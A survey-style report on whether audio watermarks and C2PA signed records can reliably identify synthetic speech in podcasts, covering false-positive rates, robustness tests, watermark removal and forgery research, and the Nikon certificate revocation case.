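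The bits may also be biased towards one value. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's decoder on 10,000 unmarked speech samples and found that it returned 0 more often than 1, so the formula badly underestimated false matches for an all-zero message. If each bit had just a 60% chance of being 0, the chance of 16 zeros in a row would be about 1 in 3,500. The tests may not be independent either, since a theme tune that causes a false match in one episode could cause one in every episode.

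A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the decoder's scores on audio known to have no watermark. AudioSeal's presence score needs this anyway, because it does not come from counting bits. Gowal and colleagues describe a method for images that ranks a new file's score against those of known unmarked files and reports a watermark only if very few of them score as high. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1 in 65,536 this way, a developer needs at least 65,535 unmarked examples, which should resemble the audio the decoder will process. Gowal and colleagues also let the software give no answer when the evidence is unclear.

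### Secret and public decoders

If a decoder is public, anyone can check a recording without having to trust the company that made it. But attackers can also use the decoder's parameters to calculate which tiny changes to a file will lower its detection score fastest. San Roman and colleagues tried this on AudioSeal and raised the decoder's error rate by about 80% while keeping the audio quality high. Attackers without the parameters had to train a substitute decoder, and they noticeably damaged the sound before achieving a 50% increase.

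San Roman and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the training code but keeping the decoder's parameters secret. Yet Facebook Research offers trained versions of AudioSeal's encoder and decoder for download. A company can follow the advice by training its own pair, but if it uses the downloaded pair, any attacker can get the same decoder. A public encoder also lets anyone add a genuine watermark to human speech.

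Keeping the decoder fully secret gives attackers less information, but the public has to trust the owner's results. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* gives the example of Meta, which uses watermarks and other marks to label some synthetic content on its platforms but offers no public tool for checking them.

In October 2026, Google opened SynthID Detector, an online service that checks files for watermarks, to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the service accepts audio and recognises watermarks from several other companies. Users upload a file and see only the result. Attackers can still alter a file, submit it again and keep the changes that stop the service from finding the watermark.

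Google's Gemini app, which can also check for SynthID, limits each user to about ten audio checks in 24 hours, covering up to three hours of sound in total. That is enough for a listener with doubts about one episode, but an aggregator could check only four 45-minute episodes a day per account. It would need a separate arrangement with Google to check everything it lists.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that laborious attacks matter less if the aim is to estimate how much synthetic content is in circulation, because removing the watermarks from a few files barely changes the estimate. This is reasonable for bulk-produced podcasts but less reassuring for a single faked recording of a politician, because the forger has a strong motive to keep trying.

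UPLEX's open-source program *audiowmark* embeds a 128-bit message using a published algorithm and a secret key. Its makers say that nobody can read or change the watermark without the key, but this protection lasts only while few people have the key. A listener would need the secret key to read the watermark, whereas anyone can check a C2PA signature without gaining the ability to sign.

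## Laboratory tests of whether audio watermarks survive processing

Watermarks that software adds to finished speech, such as AudioSeal, usually survive podcast compression. They often vanish when a neural network rebuilds the speech, which is how some clean-up tools available to producers work. Several research groups independently found this pattern in 2026, although they disagree about particular kinds of damage.

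Laboratory tests report percentages that measure different things. Bit accuracy is the share of a message's bits that a decoder reads correctly, so random guessing would average 50%. A detection rate is the share of watermarked clips in which the decoder finds a watermark. Researchers usually set the detection threshold so that the decoder also flags 1% of unmarked clips, so it would still flag about 1% of clips whose watermark had been destroyed.

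### Compression, loudness and filtering

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested four third-party audio watermarks on 46 recordings, 40 of them audiobook speech. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second (kbps), AudioSeal's decoder read 99.7% of the bits correctly and recovered the whole message from 97.8% of files, while WavMark's decoder recovered every message. AAC compression at 64 kbps did no more damage. The researchers aligned each compressed file with its original before decoding, which a real checking tool could not do, but both watermarks did just as well without alignment.

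AudioSeal's few errors were clustered. If they had been spread evenly, they would have corrupted about 5% of the 16-bit messages instead of 2.2%, so a small number of recordings probably account for most of the failures.

Harsher compression made little difference to AudioSeal. Juvela tested 1,000 clips of up to ten seconds and detected AudioSeal in all of them after MP3 or Opus compression at 32 kbps. WavMark did equally well in those two tests but fell to 83% after low-quality Ogg Vorbis compression. AudioSeal's one poor result was 57% accuracy after Opus compression with 60-millisecond frames, reported in *StreamMark* (2026). That test measured how accurately the decoder read the message, which is harder than detecting a watermark. *StreamMark* focuses on headsets and online meetings.

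The tests closest to podcast production are those of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*. Their watermark, APC, hides a complete digital signature in the sound, and anyone with the signer's public key can check it. They put 1,000 ten-second speech clips through common production steps and counted how many signatures still verified:

| Processing | Signatures that still verified |
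|---|---|
| Levelling to a standard loudness | 99.7% |
| Compressor, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages | 99.5% |
| Equaliser with a strong treble boost | 96.8% |
| MP3 at 96 kbps | 98.4% |
| Opus at 96 kbps | 96.3% |
| AAC at 128 kbps | 98.8% |
| Simulated podcast chain: filter, MP3 and a cut at the end | 99.1% |
| Five rounds of MP3 at 128 kbps | 97.9% |
| Five rounds of AAC at 128 kbps | 94.9% |

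The repeated-compression results are encouraging for audio that passes from an editor to a host and then to a social network. But Yang and colleagues recommend APC only for copies distributed at 96 to 128 kbps or more, and some speech podcasts use lower bitrates.

The effect of filtering depends on which frequencies carry the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared two released versions of AudioSeal after reducing the audio to telephone bandwidth and restoring the original sampling rate. The standard version puts most of its watermark below about 2,000 hertz, and its decoder still read 99.9% of the bits correctly. The version for live streaming uses mainly 4,000 to 6,000 hertz, which the telephone band cuts off, and its bit accuracy fell to 50.5%. Anyone relying on AudioSeal therefore needs to know which version a generator used.

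AudioSeal watermarks are harder to detect after room echo than after MP3 compression. Juvela simulated room echo and detected AudioSeal watermarks in 81.7% of clips and WavMark watermarks in all of them.

### Speed, cuts and added music

Changing the speed of a recording defeats several watermarks that survive compression. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, played 2,620 audiobook clips at 0.8 to 1.2 times their original speed. AudioSeal and WavMark both scored 51% on a detection measure where chance is 50%. The speed change shifts the watermark's pattern in time, so it no longer matches the timing the decoder is designed to detect.

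A watermark's vulnerability to speed changes matters only when somebody saves the audio at a new speed, for instance to fit a time slot or get past a matching system. Playing a file at 1.5 times speed in an app doesn't change the file. Not all watermarks have this weakness, since one by Hu and colleagues kept more than 98% of its bits after time stretching.

Test results conflict on whether AudioSeal's watermark survives cuts. In *CRAW* (2026), removing the start of a clip lowered AudioSeal's score to 0.10, but the score stayed at 0.995 when the middle or the end was removed. *StreamMark* reports a perfect score for AudioSeal after 70% of the audio was cut. How each group cut and decoded the clips may explain the difference.

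APC handles cuts well in ten-second clips but not in long episodes, because it writes at most five copies of the signature, starting at the beginning of the file. With the message length Yang and colleagues used, five copies take up about the first 19 seconds. A fan's clip from the middle of a forty-minute interview would contain no signature unless the producer had signed the interview in sections.

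Researchers have published little about music mixed under a watermarked voice. The nearest figures are Juvela's for background noise, with detection at 99.9% for AudioSeal and 98.3% for WavMark. Kazempourradi and colleagues separately tested 20 changes, including added music, shifts in pitch and speed, short excerpts and simulated re-recording. Across all 20 combined, fingerprints identified more of the altered recordings than AudioSeal did. A fingerprint may therefore be the better soft binding for heavily edited audio, provided somebody registered the original.

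### Neural codecs and vocoders

MP3 compression throws away detail but keeps a version of the original waveform. A neural codec turns speech into a compact code and generates a new waveform from it. A vocoder, the part of many speech generators that produces the final sound, generates a waveform from a description of the speech's frequencies. Either can reproduce the words and the voice while leaving out the watermark. Podcast hosts distribute ordinary MP3 files, so a normal download does not regenerate the waveform, but Hu and colleagues note that neural codecs are becoming common in tools for generating and editing speech.

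Juvela tested the AudioSeal watermark against six neural codecs. The detection rate was 100% after DAC. After EnCodec, which was part of AudioSeal's training, it was 99% at the higher of two bitrates and 63% at the lower. After the other four codecs, it was between 0.9% and 2.2%, about chance level. Another watermark, WavMark, survived only DAC.

None of three older watermarks, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, reliably survived both vocoders and neural codecs. Mou and colleagues tried three vocoders on synthetic Mandarin speech and detected AudioSeal in 90.8%, 1.3% and 0.5% of clips. WavMark scored about 1% with all three. Timbre, whose designers had trained it against simulated vocoder damage, scored 100% with all three but only 4% to 83% with neural codecs.

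The exact model also matters. BigVGAN was the vocoder that left AudioSeal detectable in 90.8% of clips. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BigVGAN's second version on English audiobook clips and detected AudioSeal in no more than 10% of them, as reported in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*. Similarly, DAC removed AudioSeal from about half the clips or more in the Mandarin tests, which used lower bitrates than Juvela's.

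### What the more robust watermarks give up

Making a watermark louder does not necessarily help. When Kazempourradi and colleagues doubled the strength of AudioSeal's streaming version, its survival after MP3 compression did not measurably improve. Its score on PESQ, an automatic comparison of processed speech with the original that tops out at about 4.6, fell from 4.55 to 4.39. Designers who want a watermark to survive neural codecs have instead put it into features of the speech that codecs preserve, or trained it against the codecs themselves. The rows of this table use different test clips and measures, so they show each design's own compromise and do not rank the designs:

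| Watermark | Ordinary compression | Neural codecs | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal, as tested by Juvela | 100% detection after MP3 at 32 kbps | 1–2% on four codecs, 63–100% on two | PESQ 4.34 |
| Juvela's design trained on two codecs | 87% detection after MP3 at 32 kbps | 63–98% detection | PESQ 4.39 |
| NeuMark, more robust version (Wu and colleagues) | No MP3 test | 88% average score, where chance is 50% | PESQ 2.32 |
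| Most codec-focused version by Hu and colleagues | No MP3 test | 97% of bits after one form of EnCodec, near chance after another | PESQ 3.43 |
| DuraMark (Mou and colleagues) | 98% detection after MP3 at 32 kbps | 97–98% detection | Listeners' rating 4.04 out of 5, against 4.05 unmarked |

Juvela's design preserved sound quality but was unreliable under ordinary processing. A listening test with 26 people found no clear difference between watermarked and original speech. But the decoder missed 3% of unprocessed clips, and simulated room echo cut detection to 25%. A version trained only on EnCodec was detectable in 99.7% of clips after EnCodec but in only 21% of unprocessed ones. AudioSeal would probably be the better choice for ordinary distribution, since nearly every podcast goes through MP3 or AAC and few go through a neural codec.

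NeuMark survived neural codecs better than AudioSeal, averaging 88% to AudioSeal's 70%, and scored 90% after changes of speed. It failed with WavTokenizer, a codec that compresses speech so heavily that it leaves little room for a watermark. NeuMark's PESQ score, a measure of speech quality, was much lower than AudioSeal's (2.32 versus 4.43), but much of the loss comes from the neural codec that NeuMark uses to rebuild the speech. Wu and colleagues also trained a version that distorts the speech less. It scored 2.50 when compared with the original recording and 4.36 when compared with the same speech rebuilt without a watermark.

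The loss of quality therefore depends on the source of the speech. Passing a human recording through NeuMark would noticeably degrade it, but if a generator already produces speech through such a codec, there is no higher-quality original to degrade. *NeuMark-Native* (2026) adds the watermark inside such a generator and reports naturalness close to that of unmarked synthetic speech.

Hu and colleagues also rebuild the speech, and they measured how much this lowers quality by training a similar system with no watermark. It scored 3.79 on PESQ, while untouched audio scored 4.64. Rebuilding alone therefore accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.2-point gap between untouched audio and their most codec-focused version. That version still failed when EnCodec processed audio at a lower sampling rate.

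DuraMark, which hides its pattern in the lengths of syllables, has the best reported results. Mou and colleagues detected it in more than 95% of clips after each of 18 kinds of processing, including every codec and vocoder they tried, even when software had to transcribe the speech first. Eleven listeners rated the marked speech as natural as unmarked speech from the same generator. These figures come from the designers' own tests on Mandarin speech, without cuts or speed changes. Detection was also less reliable in shorter passages. With automatic transcription, it was 94.2% in passages of 17 to 32 syllables and 99.2% in passages of 65 to 100.

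### Clean-up tools that erase watermarks

Speech enhancement, which removes noise and echo, is a routine production step. A watermark is a faint signal added to speech, much like noise, so an enhancer might remove it too.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether six watermarks survived six speech enhancers, using 200 audiobook clips. Four of the enhancers, used alone, did little harm to the watermarks. Average detection was 99.7% after DeepFilterNet3 and 98.0% after Demucs, which both estimate the clean signal from the noisy one. It was 94.2% and 92.8% after two models that generate a new spectrogram of the speech but change clean recordings very little.

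The other two enhancers use a language model to rewrite the speech as a series of codes, then generate a new waveform from those codes. Both enhancers almost completely erased five of the six watermarks, including AudioSeal and WavMark. The sixth, AlignMark, remained detectable in 28.0% of clips after one enhancer and 9.5% after the other.

A producer could therefore erase a watermark without knowing it was there. Suppose a show uses a watermarked synthetic voice for its introduction and a person for the interview, and the producer runs the finished episode through an enhancer of this kind. The introduction would still be synthetic, but a decoder would probably find no watermark in it. That result would not show whether the mark had been removed by accident or on purpose.

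Enhancement can also damage a mark that a human speaker wants to keep. Yang and colleagues enhanced 300 clips signed with APC. The signature verified in 82.7% of them after a version of Demucs and in 62.0% after DeepFilterNet3, the enhancer that had done the least harm in the other study. APC is more fragile to enhancement because its decoder must recover more than a thousand bits carrying a message, its signature and error-correcting data, whereas detecting AudioSeal only requires enough evidence that some pattern is present. Gentler processing raised the verification rate to between 83% and 87% when the researchers limited how much noise DeepFilterNet3 could remove, and to 97.3% when they mixed half of the original sound back in after Demucs.

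A podcaster who signs a human recording can clean the audio before adding the watermark, so the clean-up can't remove it, but a synthetic voice is already watermarked when the buyer receives it. Neither study used the commercial clean-up products sold to podcasters, so the results don't show how often clean-up accidentally removes watermarks.

Watermark designers have begun to account for software that reconstructs speech. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* treats enhancement as a separate test category. AlignMark appears to follow the approach of *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026), which shapes the watermark to resemble speech and concentrates it where someone is speaking, so that software rebuilding the voice tends to rebuild the watermark too. This approach requires a stronger watermark. After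 the same pass through EnCodec, clips with AlignMark scored 0.869 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, compared with 0.943 for clips with AudioSeal.

Deliberate removal is more effective than accidental removal. Zhong and colleagues also combined enhancement with other processing, using only the watermarked file and without knowing the watermark's design. After the most effective combination, AlignMark was detectable in 6.5% of clips and each of the other five watermarks in at most 1.5%. The speech still scored about 4 out of 5 on an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings. The process can change the character of the voice, which would matter more to someone faking a particular politician than to a bulk publisher using an anonymous narrator.

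### Earlier benchmarks

*AudioMarkBench* (2024) was the first systematic benchmark of how well audio watermarks resist removal and forgery. It tested three watermarks against 15 kinds of change to the audio and concluded that they were not robust enough. *SoK* (2025) surveyed 22 designs and reproduced nine of them, covering speech and music.

Watermarks remain vulnerable to deliberate removal, as research concluded in 2024, and the 2026 tests found that many neural codecs and some enhancers also threaten them. They survive the MP3 and AAC compression that podcasts normally go through better than the 2024 conclusion suggested. *AudioMarkBench* also found that survival varied with the speaker's sex and language after some changes to the audio. The 2026 experiments described here don't settle whether newer watermarks have the same problem. If they do, synthetic speech in some languages could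 be harder to identify.

*AWARE* (2025) introduced a watermark but declined to call it the state of the art because such claims are "particularly tenuous in this domain". Results for simple noise support this caution. At the same noise level, Mou and colleagues detected the AudioSeal watermark in every clip, while Zhong and colleagues detected it in 60%. Mou's group used synthetic Mandarin speech and Zhong's used English audiobooks, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap. *LambdaMark* (2026) also found that noise was enough to badly weaken older watermarks.

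### From test clips to podcasts

Most new watermarks, including APC, NeuMark and DuraMark, were shown to be robust in tests run by their own designers. These designers chose which kinds of damage to test and usually trained their watermarks to withstand some of them. They had less reason to find the best settings for rival systems. The MP3 results for AudioSeal and WavMark deserve more confidence because several groups with no stake in either watermark obtained them. The failures with neural codecs are also well supported because three groups found them, although all three were promoting alternatives.

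Much of the evidence comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of individual volunteers reading books aloud, whereas podcasts have interruptions, laughter, cheap microphones and music. Yang and colleagues also tested APC on other recordings. After Ogg Vorbis compression, it verified in 99.3% of LibriSpeech clips but only 90.0% of clips from company earnings calls.

The clips are also short, at most 2.5 seconds in Hu and colleagues' tests and at most 10 seconds in Juvela's and Yang's. Results for whole episodes could be better or worse, depending on whether synthetic speech fills the episode or lasts only a few seconds.

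The tests fall furthest short of an aggregator's needs on false matches. A threshold that flags 1% of unmarked clips is convenient for comparing watermarks, but at that error rate an aggregator checking 60,000 unmarked episodes a day would wrongly flag 600 of them. Small tests cannot show that a stricter threshold works. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false detections by AudioSeal or WavMark in their 46 recordings, but the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%. They calculate that a tester would need 3,688 unmarked recordings with no false detections to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

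These experiments seldom include commercial watermarks. One exception is Perth, which Resemble AI builds into its Chatterbox speech generator, and its results are mediocre. Its decoder wrongly flagged two of the 46 unmarked recordings as watermarked, and after MP3 compression it found the watermark in only 83% of the clips in its worst group. The comparisons by Kazempourradi, Zhong, Juvela, Wu and Mou do not include Google's SynthID, so a platform that wants to know how well it survives in podcasts has to guess from results for watermarks with different designs.

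## Security research on forged and misleading marks

An attacker may want synthetic speech to pass as human-made in order to fake an interview, or human speech to pass as synthetic in order to discredit a genuine one. An accurate mark can also mislead, for example when an app labels a human conversation "AI" because software removed some background noise. Researchers have tested attacks on signed records almost entirely on photographs and AI images, so only some of their findings apply to audio. Studies of forged watermarks, however, have used recordings of human speech.

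### The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera add C2PA records to photographs. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. The fault was in its multiple-exposure feature, which combines several shots into one picture. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the feature accepted an image file from another camera, and the Z6 III then signed the combined picture as its own. Horshack did not have to break the camera's cryptography.

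PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and that checking software accepted it. Nikon had by then suspended the service. The company told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that the records on their photographs no longer proved where the pictures came from, according to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Honest photographers lost their proof of origin too, because nobody could tell from a signature alone whether someone had used the flaw.

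Accounts differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel reported it as done on 22 September 2025, while Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date it to November. Revoking the certificates did not stop the false signatures from working. Nikon could remove a certificate from a camera only when the owner connected it to the company's cloud service, so a camera that stayed offline could keep signing. Verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, although Horshack's pictures failed verification when somebody switched that check on.

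In 2026, months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues tested an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and another tool, Verifieddit, as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit's correct result apparently had another cause. Nikon's signing service was still switched off that August, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

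The Nikon case involved photographs, but much of it could also happen with an audio recorder. Some recorders can mix new sound with a stored file, and one that signed the mix as newly captured sound would have the same flaw. A field recorder may also go months without an internet connection, so it could keep signing long after its maker withdrew the certificate.

One defence for cameras has no direct equivalent in audio. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes software that can verify whether a camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat picture on a screen. As of December 2026, the software works only for still images. A single microphone does not measure depth in this way, so the check would not help with a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

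### Gaps in C2PA's checks

The C2PA specification makes the check for revoked certificates optional, so the tools that accepted Horshack's picture were not breaking its rules. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that leaving the check optional defeats every security goal they examined, because anyone with a compromised key can keep signing files that pass validation.

To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A tool that does check has to ask the issuer's server about one certificate at a time, which reveals to the issuer whose file somebody is examining. The specification forbids the main alternative, which is to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this alternative protects privacy better, and they seem to be right, because downloading the whole list does not reveal which file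 prompted the search.

docs.rs' *encypher-c2pa 1.0.0* documents a tool that checks for revoked certificates offline, using only the revocation evidence stored in the record itself. It therefore always gives the same answer for the same file and settings. But evidence attached at signing cannot show that the issuer revoked the certificate later.

This gap also weakens a defence against forgers who sign AI images with a stolen certificate. Young and colleagues expect a good checking tool to catch such a forgery if somebody has reported the theft and the tool's trust information is up to date. Nikon publicly announced its flaw, but a major tool still accepted the signature.

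Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme, and a selection of checking tools. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, had already published criticism of C2PA in 2024. Part of their work is a formal analysis, a mathematical study of how a protocol can run when an attacker can intercept and replace messages. Their examples are all images, but C2PA signs MP3s with the same protocol, so the formal results should apply to audio too. Individual tools may behave differently with different formats.

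C2PA claims only that a tool can detect tampering with a record and changes to the bytes that its hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system should also ensure that the signing and checking software agree on the time-stamp, that different tools reach the same verdict, and that a change to any byte shows. Some of their criticism therefore concerns goals that C2PA never set. The revocation problem is more serious because it also undermines C2PA's own goals.

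Golaszewski and colleagues found through formal analysis that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without detection, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. They changed the date on an image this way, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the present time, so an attacker should be able to make an old recording look newly signed, but not make a new one look old. Someone could then present a politician's remarks from years ago as a response to this week's news. Removing the time-stamp could also make an honest record impossible to verify once the signer's certificate expires.

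Expiry is already making provenance checks fail without any attacker. An image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Podcast episodes often stay available for years, so those signed without a durable time-stamp could eventually fail in the same way.

Attackers can also change the parts of a file that the hash doesn't cover. C2PA lets a signing tool exclude parts of a file from the hash so that, for example, a photographer can later remove a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded location data. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into a photograph from the phone, and the checking tool ProofMode Verify displayed it without detecting the change. If an audio tool excluded an episode's title and description, somebody could similarly attach a false name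 or date to unaltered sound. No audio test shows whether current tools exclude these fields.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that some tools disagreed about whether a record was valid, and even about whether AI had generated an image. They blame permissive rules, missing information such as which version of the specification a record follows, and weak certification. C2PA certifies products largely on their makers' reports, without examining the source code or testing how the products work, and it sets no security requirements for tools that check records. A podcast app could therefore use a certified tool and still show listeners a different result from a competitor's app.

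Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but they do not list these changes in their summary. They also say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Under its guiding principles, the specifications should establish only whether statements belong to a file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, not whether they are good or bad. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about false labels, but accepting a certificate that its issuer has revoked is a failure of the check itself.

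Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their findings matter less for sorting bulk synthetic podcasts, because a company that truthfully signs its output as synthetic has little reason to use a revoked certificate or alter a date. The security gaps matter most when a provenance record is the main evidence that a recording is human-made, because people have more reason to forge that claim.

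### Watermarks on human speech

Because AudioSeal's encoder is public, anyone can add its watermark to human speech. In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) ran the encoder on recordings of people, and the decoder found the watermark in all 1,600 resulting files. They used the human recordings as a stand-in for synthetic speech, but the result also shows that the decoder detects the watermark whether the speaker is a person or a machine.

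An attacker without the encoder can copy a watermark from another file. AudioSeal shapes each watermark to fit the speech it is hidden under, so a copy fits a different speaker badly. Faziludeen and colleagues still pushed 22% of human utterances over the decoder's default threshold by transferring watermarks between speakers and choosing the copies that damaged the sound least. When they could also see the decoder's scores and choose the best of ten copies, the share rose to 60%. The forged files sounded somewhat worse, with a PESQ score of about 3.4, compared with about 4.0 for speech with its own watermark.

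Copying an existing watermark is easier than forgery appeared to be in 2024, because the attacker does not have to compute a new watermark. That year, *AudioMarkBench* found that attackers who could only query a decoder had to damage the audio substantially to forge a watermark.

Faziludeen and colleagues also simulated a platform on which 2% of files were human speech with forged watermarks and another 2% were synthetic speech with weakened watermarks. When they set the threshold to make the two error rates equal, the decoder wrongly flagged 1.6% of human-made files and missed 1.6% of synthetic ones. They consider this unacceptable, since someone who watches 81 short videos a day would see about one false warning daily. But the result depends heavily on how much tampering they assumed. The forged files made up about 2.1% of the human-made ones, enough to account for all the false warnings.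 Real platforms could have much less forgery, or much more during an election.

An attacker can also replace one watermark with another. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports success rates of nearly 100% in overwriting the watermarks of three leading systems. The audio would still carry a watermark, but a decoder would attribute it to the wrong source. If a company uses watermark messages to trace a fake to the customer who requested it, this attack could hide the culprit or implicate someone else.

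Some human recordings look watermarked even though nobody has tampered with them. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested AudioSeal's decoder on 1,000 human recordings without watermarks and found that it flagged 4.3% of them. At the same threshold, the decoder had flagged only 0.7% of unwatermarked speech from a synthetic voice model, so a developer who sets a threshold on synthetic speech may badly underestimate the errors on human speech. At a rate of 4.3%, an aggregator that checked one clip from each of 60,000 human-made episodes a day would wrongly flag about 2,600 of them. The 4.3% rate is consistent with the small test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which could not rule out a rate as high as 7.7%.

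Compression can make the problem worse. After eight rounds of the neural codec EnCodec, AudioSeal's decoder flagged 79% of the same human recordings, though few podcasts go through EnCodec even once. Eight rounds of Opus, an ordinary format for online audio, raised the rate to only 7%. WavMark, Timbre and CRAW flagged at most 2.5% of unmarked synthetic speech with every codec tested, so not all watermarks produce such large errors.

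A detector of synthetic speech may react to watermarks even if it is not supposed to use them. Developers train detectors on human and synthetic speech, and some generators watermark everything they produce, so a detector can learn to recognise the watermark instead of the sound of synthesis. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors on the same recordings, except that one detector's synthetic examples all carried Resemble AI's Perth watermark. When they added Perth to human speech, the detector trained with watermarks labelled 58% of the recordings fake, compared with 0.3% for the other. It also missed 80% of synthetic recordings that had no watermark, compared with 37% for the other.

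A commercial detector had a milder version of the problem. It wrongly flagged 4 of 100 human recordings as synthetic before Müller and Debus added the Perth watermark, and 13 afterwards. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech marked with Perth. Removing the watermark from synthetic speech did not help it evade detection, because this detector also recognised other signs of synthesis and caught nearly every fake. Müller also works for Resemble AI.

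The tests on human speech used different recordings and thresholds, so the rates below are not a ranking of attacks:

| What happened to the human speech | Software that judged it | Wrongly flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AudioSeal decoder | 4.3% | *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* |
| Eight rounds of Opus | AudioSeal decoder | 7.0% | *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* |
| Eight rounds of the neural codec Mimi | AudioSeal decoder | 42.2% | *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* |
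| Watermark copied from another speaker | AudioSeal decoder | 22.4% | Faziludeen and colleagues |
| Best of ten copied watermarks, chosen by decoder score | AudioSeal decoder | 60.1% | Faziludeen and colleagues |
| AudioSeal watermark added | Commercial detector | 7%, up from 4% | Müller and Debus |
| Perth watermark added | Commercial detector | 13%, up from 4% | Müller and Debus |

With only 100 recordings per watermark, the commercial detector's small rise for AudioSeal could be due to chance.

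Developers can fairly easily stop detectors from relying on watermarks. Müller and Debus retrained their detector on human and synthetic speech, each with and without the Perth watermark, so that the watermark no longer predicted whether speech was synthetic. Adding Perth to human speech then changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. Forged watermarks are harder to prevent. Keeping the encoder secret stops outsiders from marking speech directly, but they may still be able to copy watermarks from a company's published audio. Platforms can limit the harm by treating a watermark as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that a recording is synthetic.

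### Signed records and watermarks that contradict each other

A watermark can also expose a false signed record. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 AI images and gave each an invisible watermark identifying it as synthetic. They then signed the images with C2PA records that listed only an edit in a photo program and omitted the digital source type, which would have disclosed the use of AI. They point out that C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made a file. Every signature was valid and every watermark was readable, but the records contradicted the watermarks.

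Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of these images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool, which displayed it as edited by a person and did not mention AI. The tool's only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. A certificate from the trust list would have removed that warning. To catch such cases, they wrote a program that compares the two marks. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. Three-quarters of the contradictory images had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing.

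The researchers left audio to future work, and a check that compares the watermark with the signed record would probably be less accurate on audio. The check works only if the watermark survives, and in laboratory tests some speech enhancers erased most audio watermarks. Someone who removed the watermark and then signed a false record would leave no contradiction between the two. The decoder must also rarely detect watermarks that are not there. If a platform used AudioSeal with the threshold that flagged 4.3% of human recordings, it would accuse many honest signers of hiding AI use.

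A podcast's provenance record can also contradict its watermark without any dishonesty. Suppose a producer buys a watermarked synthetic voice for a show's introduction, mixes it with a human interview, and exports the episode from a program that records only that somebody edited it. C2PA does not require the program to search for existing watermarks, so the finished episode would carry an AI watermark but have no mention of AI in its record. A decoder that locates the watermark within the episode could help resolve the contradiction by showing that it covers only the introduction.

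Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, recommend keeping such disagreements visible instead of combining all the evidence into a single score. They also argue that evidence strong enough to justify a closer look may be far too weak to support a public accusation. Their review mainly covers images and video, but the advice also suits podcasts, where a contradiction may come from a forger, a careless export or a faulty decoder.

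### Accurate marks that mislead

Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal attack" for a deception that makes authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. One of their scenarios requires no false statement. An attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool truthfully records that AI modified part of the picture. A checking site that reports only that AI generated or modified the image then casts doubt on the whole photograph. The researchers recommend that sites show the original picture and the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

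Keeping the watermark encoder secret does not prevent this kind of attack. If an AI editing service watermarks everything it returns, an attacker can submit a genuine recording for a minor edit and get it back with a valid watermark. A watermark that means only "AI made or edited this" cannot distinguish the edited recording from a cloned voice. A signed record can describe the edit, but listeners will see the description only if the record survives distribution and the app displays it.

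The same thing can happen to an honest producer. Suppose a reporter records an interview in a café and uses an AI tool to remove background noise. Under C2PA's guidance, the record should say that a generative model enhanced an existing recording. This is true, but an app that shortened it to "made with AI" would give the interview the same label as a show with no human speakers. A producer may not even have chosen to use AI. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically. A recording app that used AI to remove noise by default would create the same problem.

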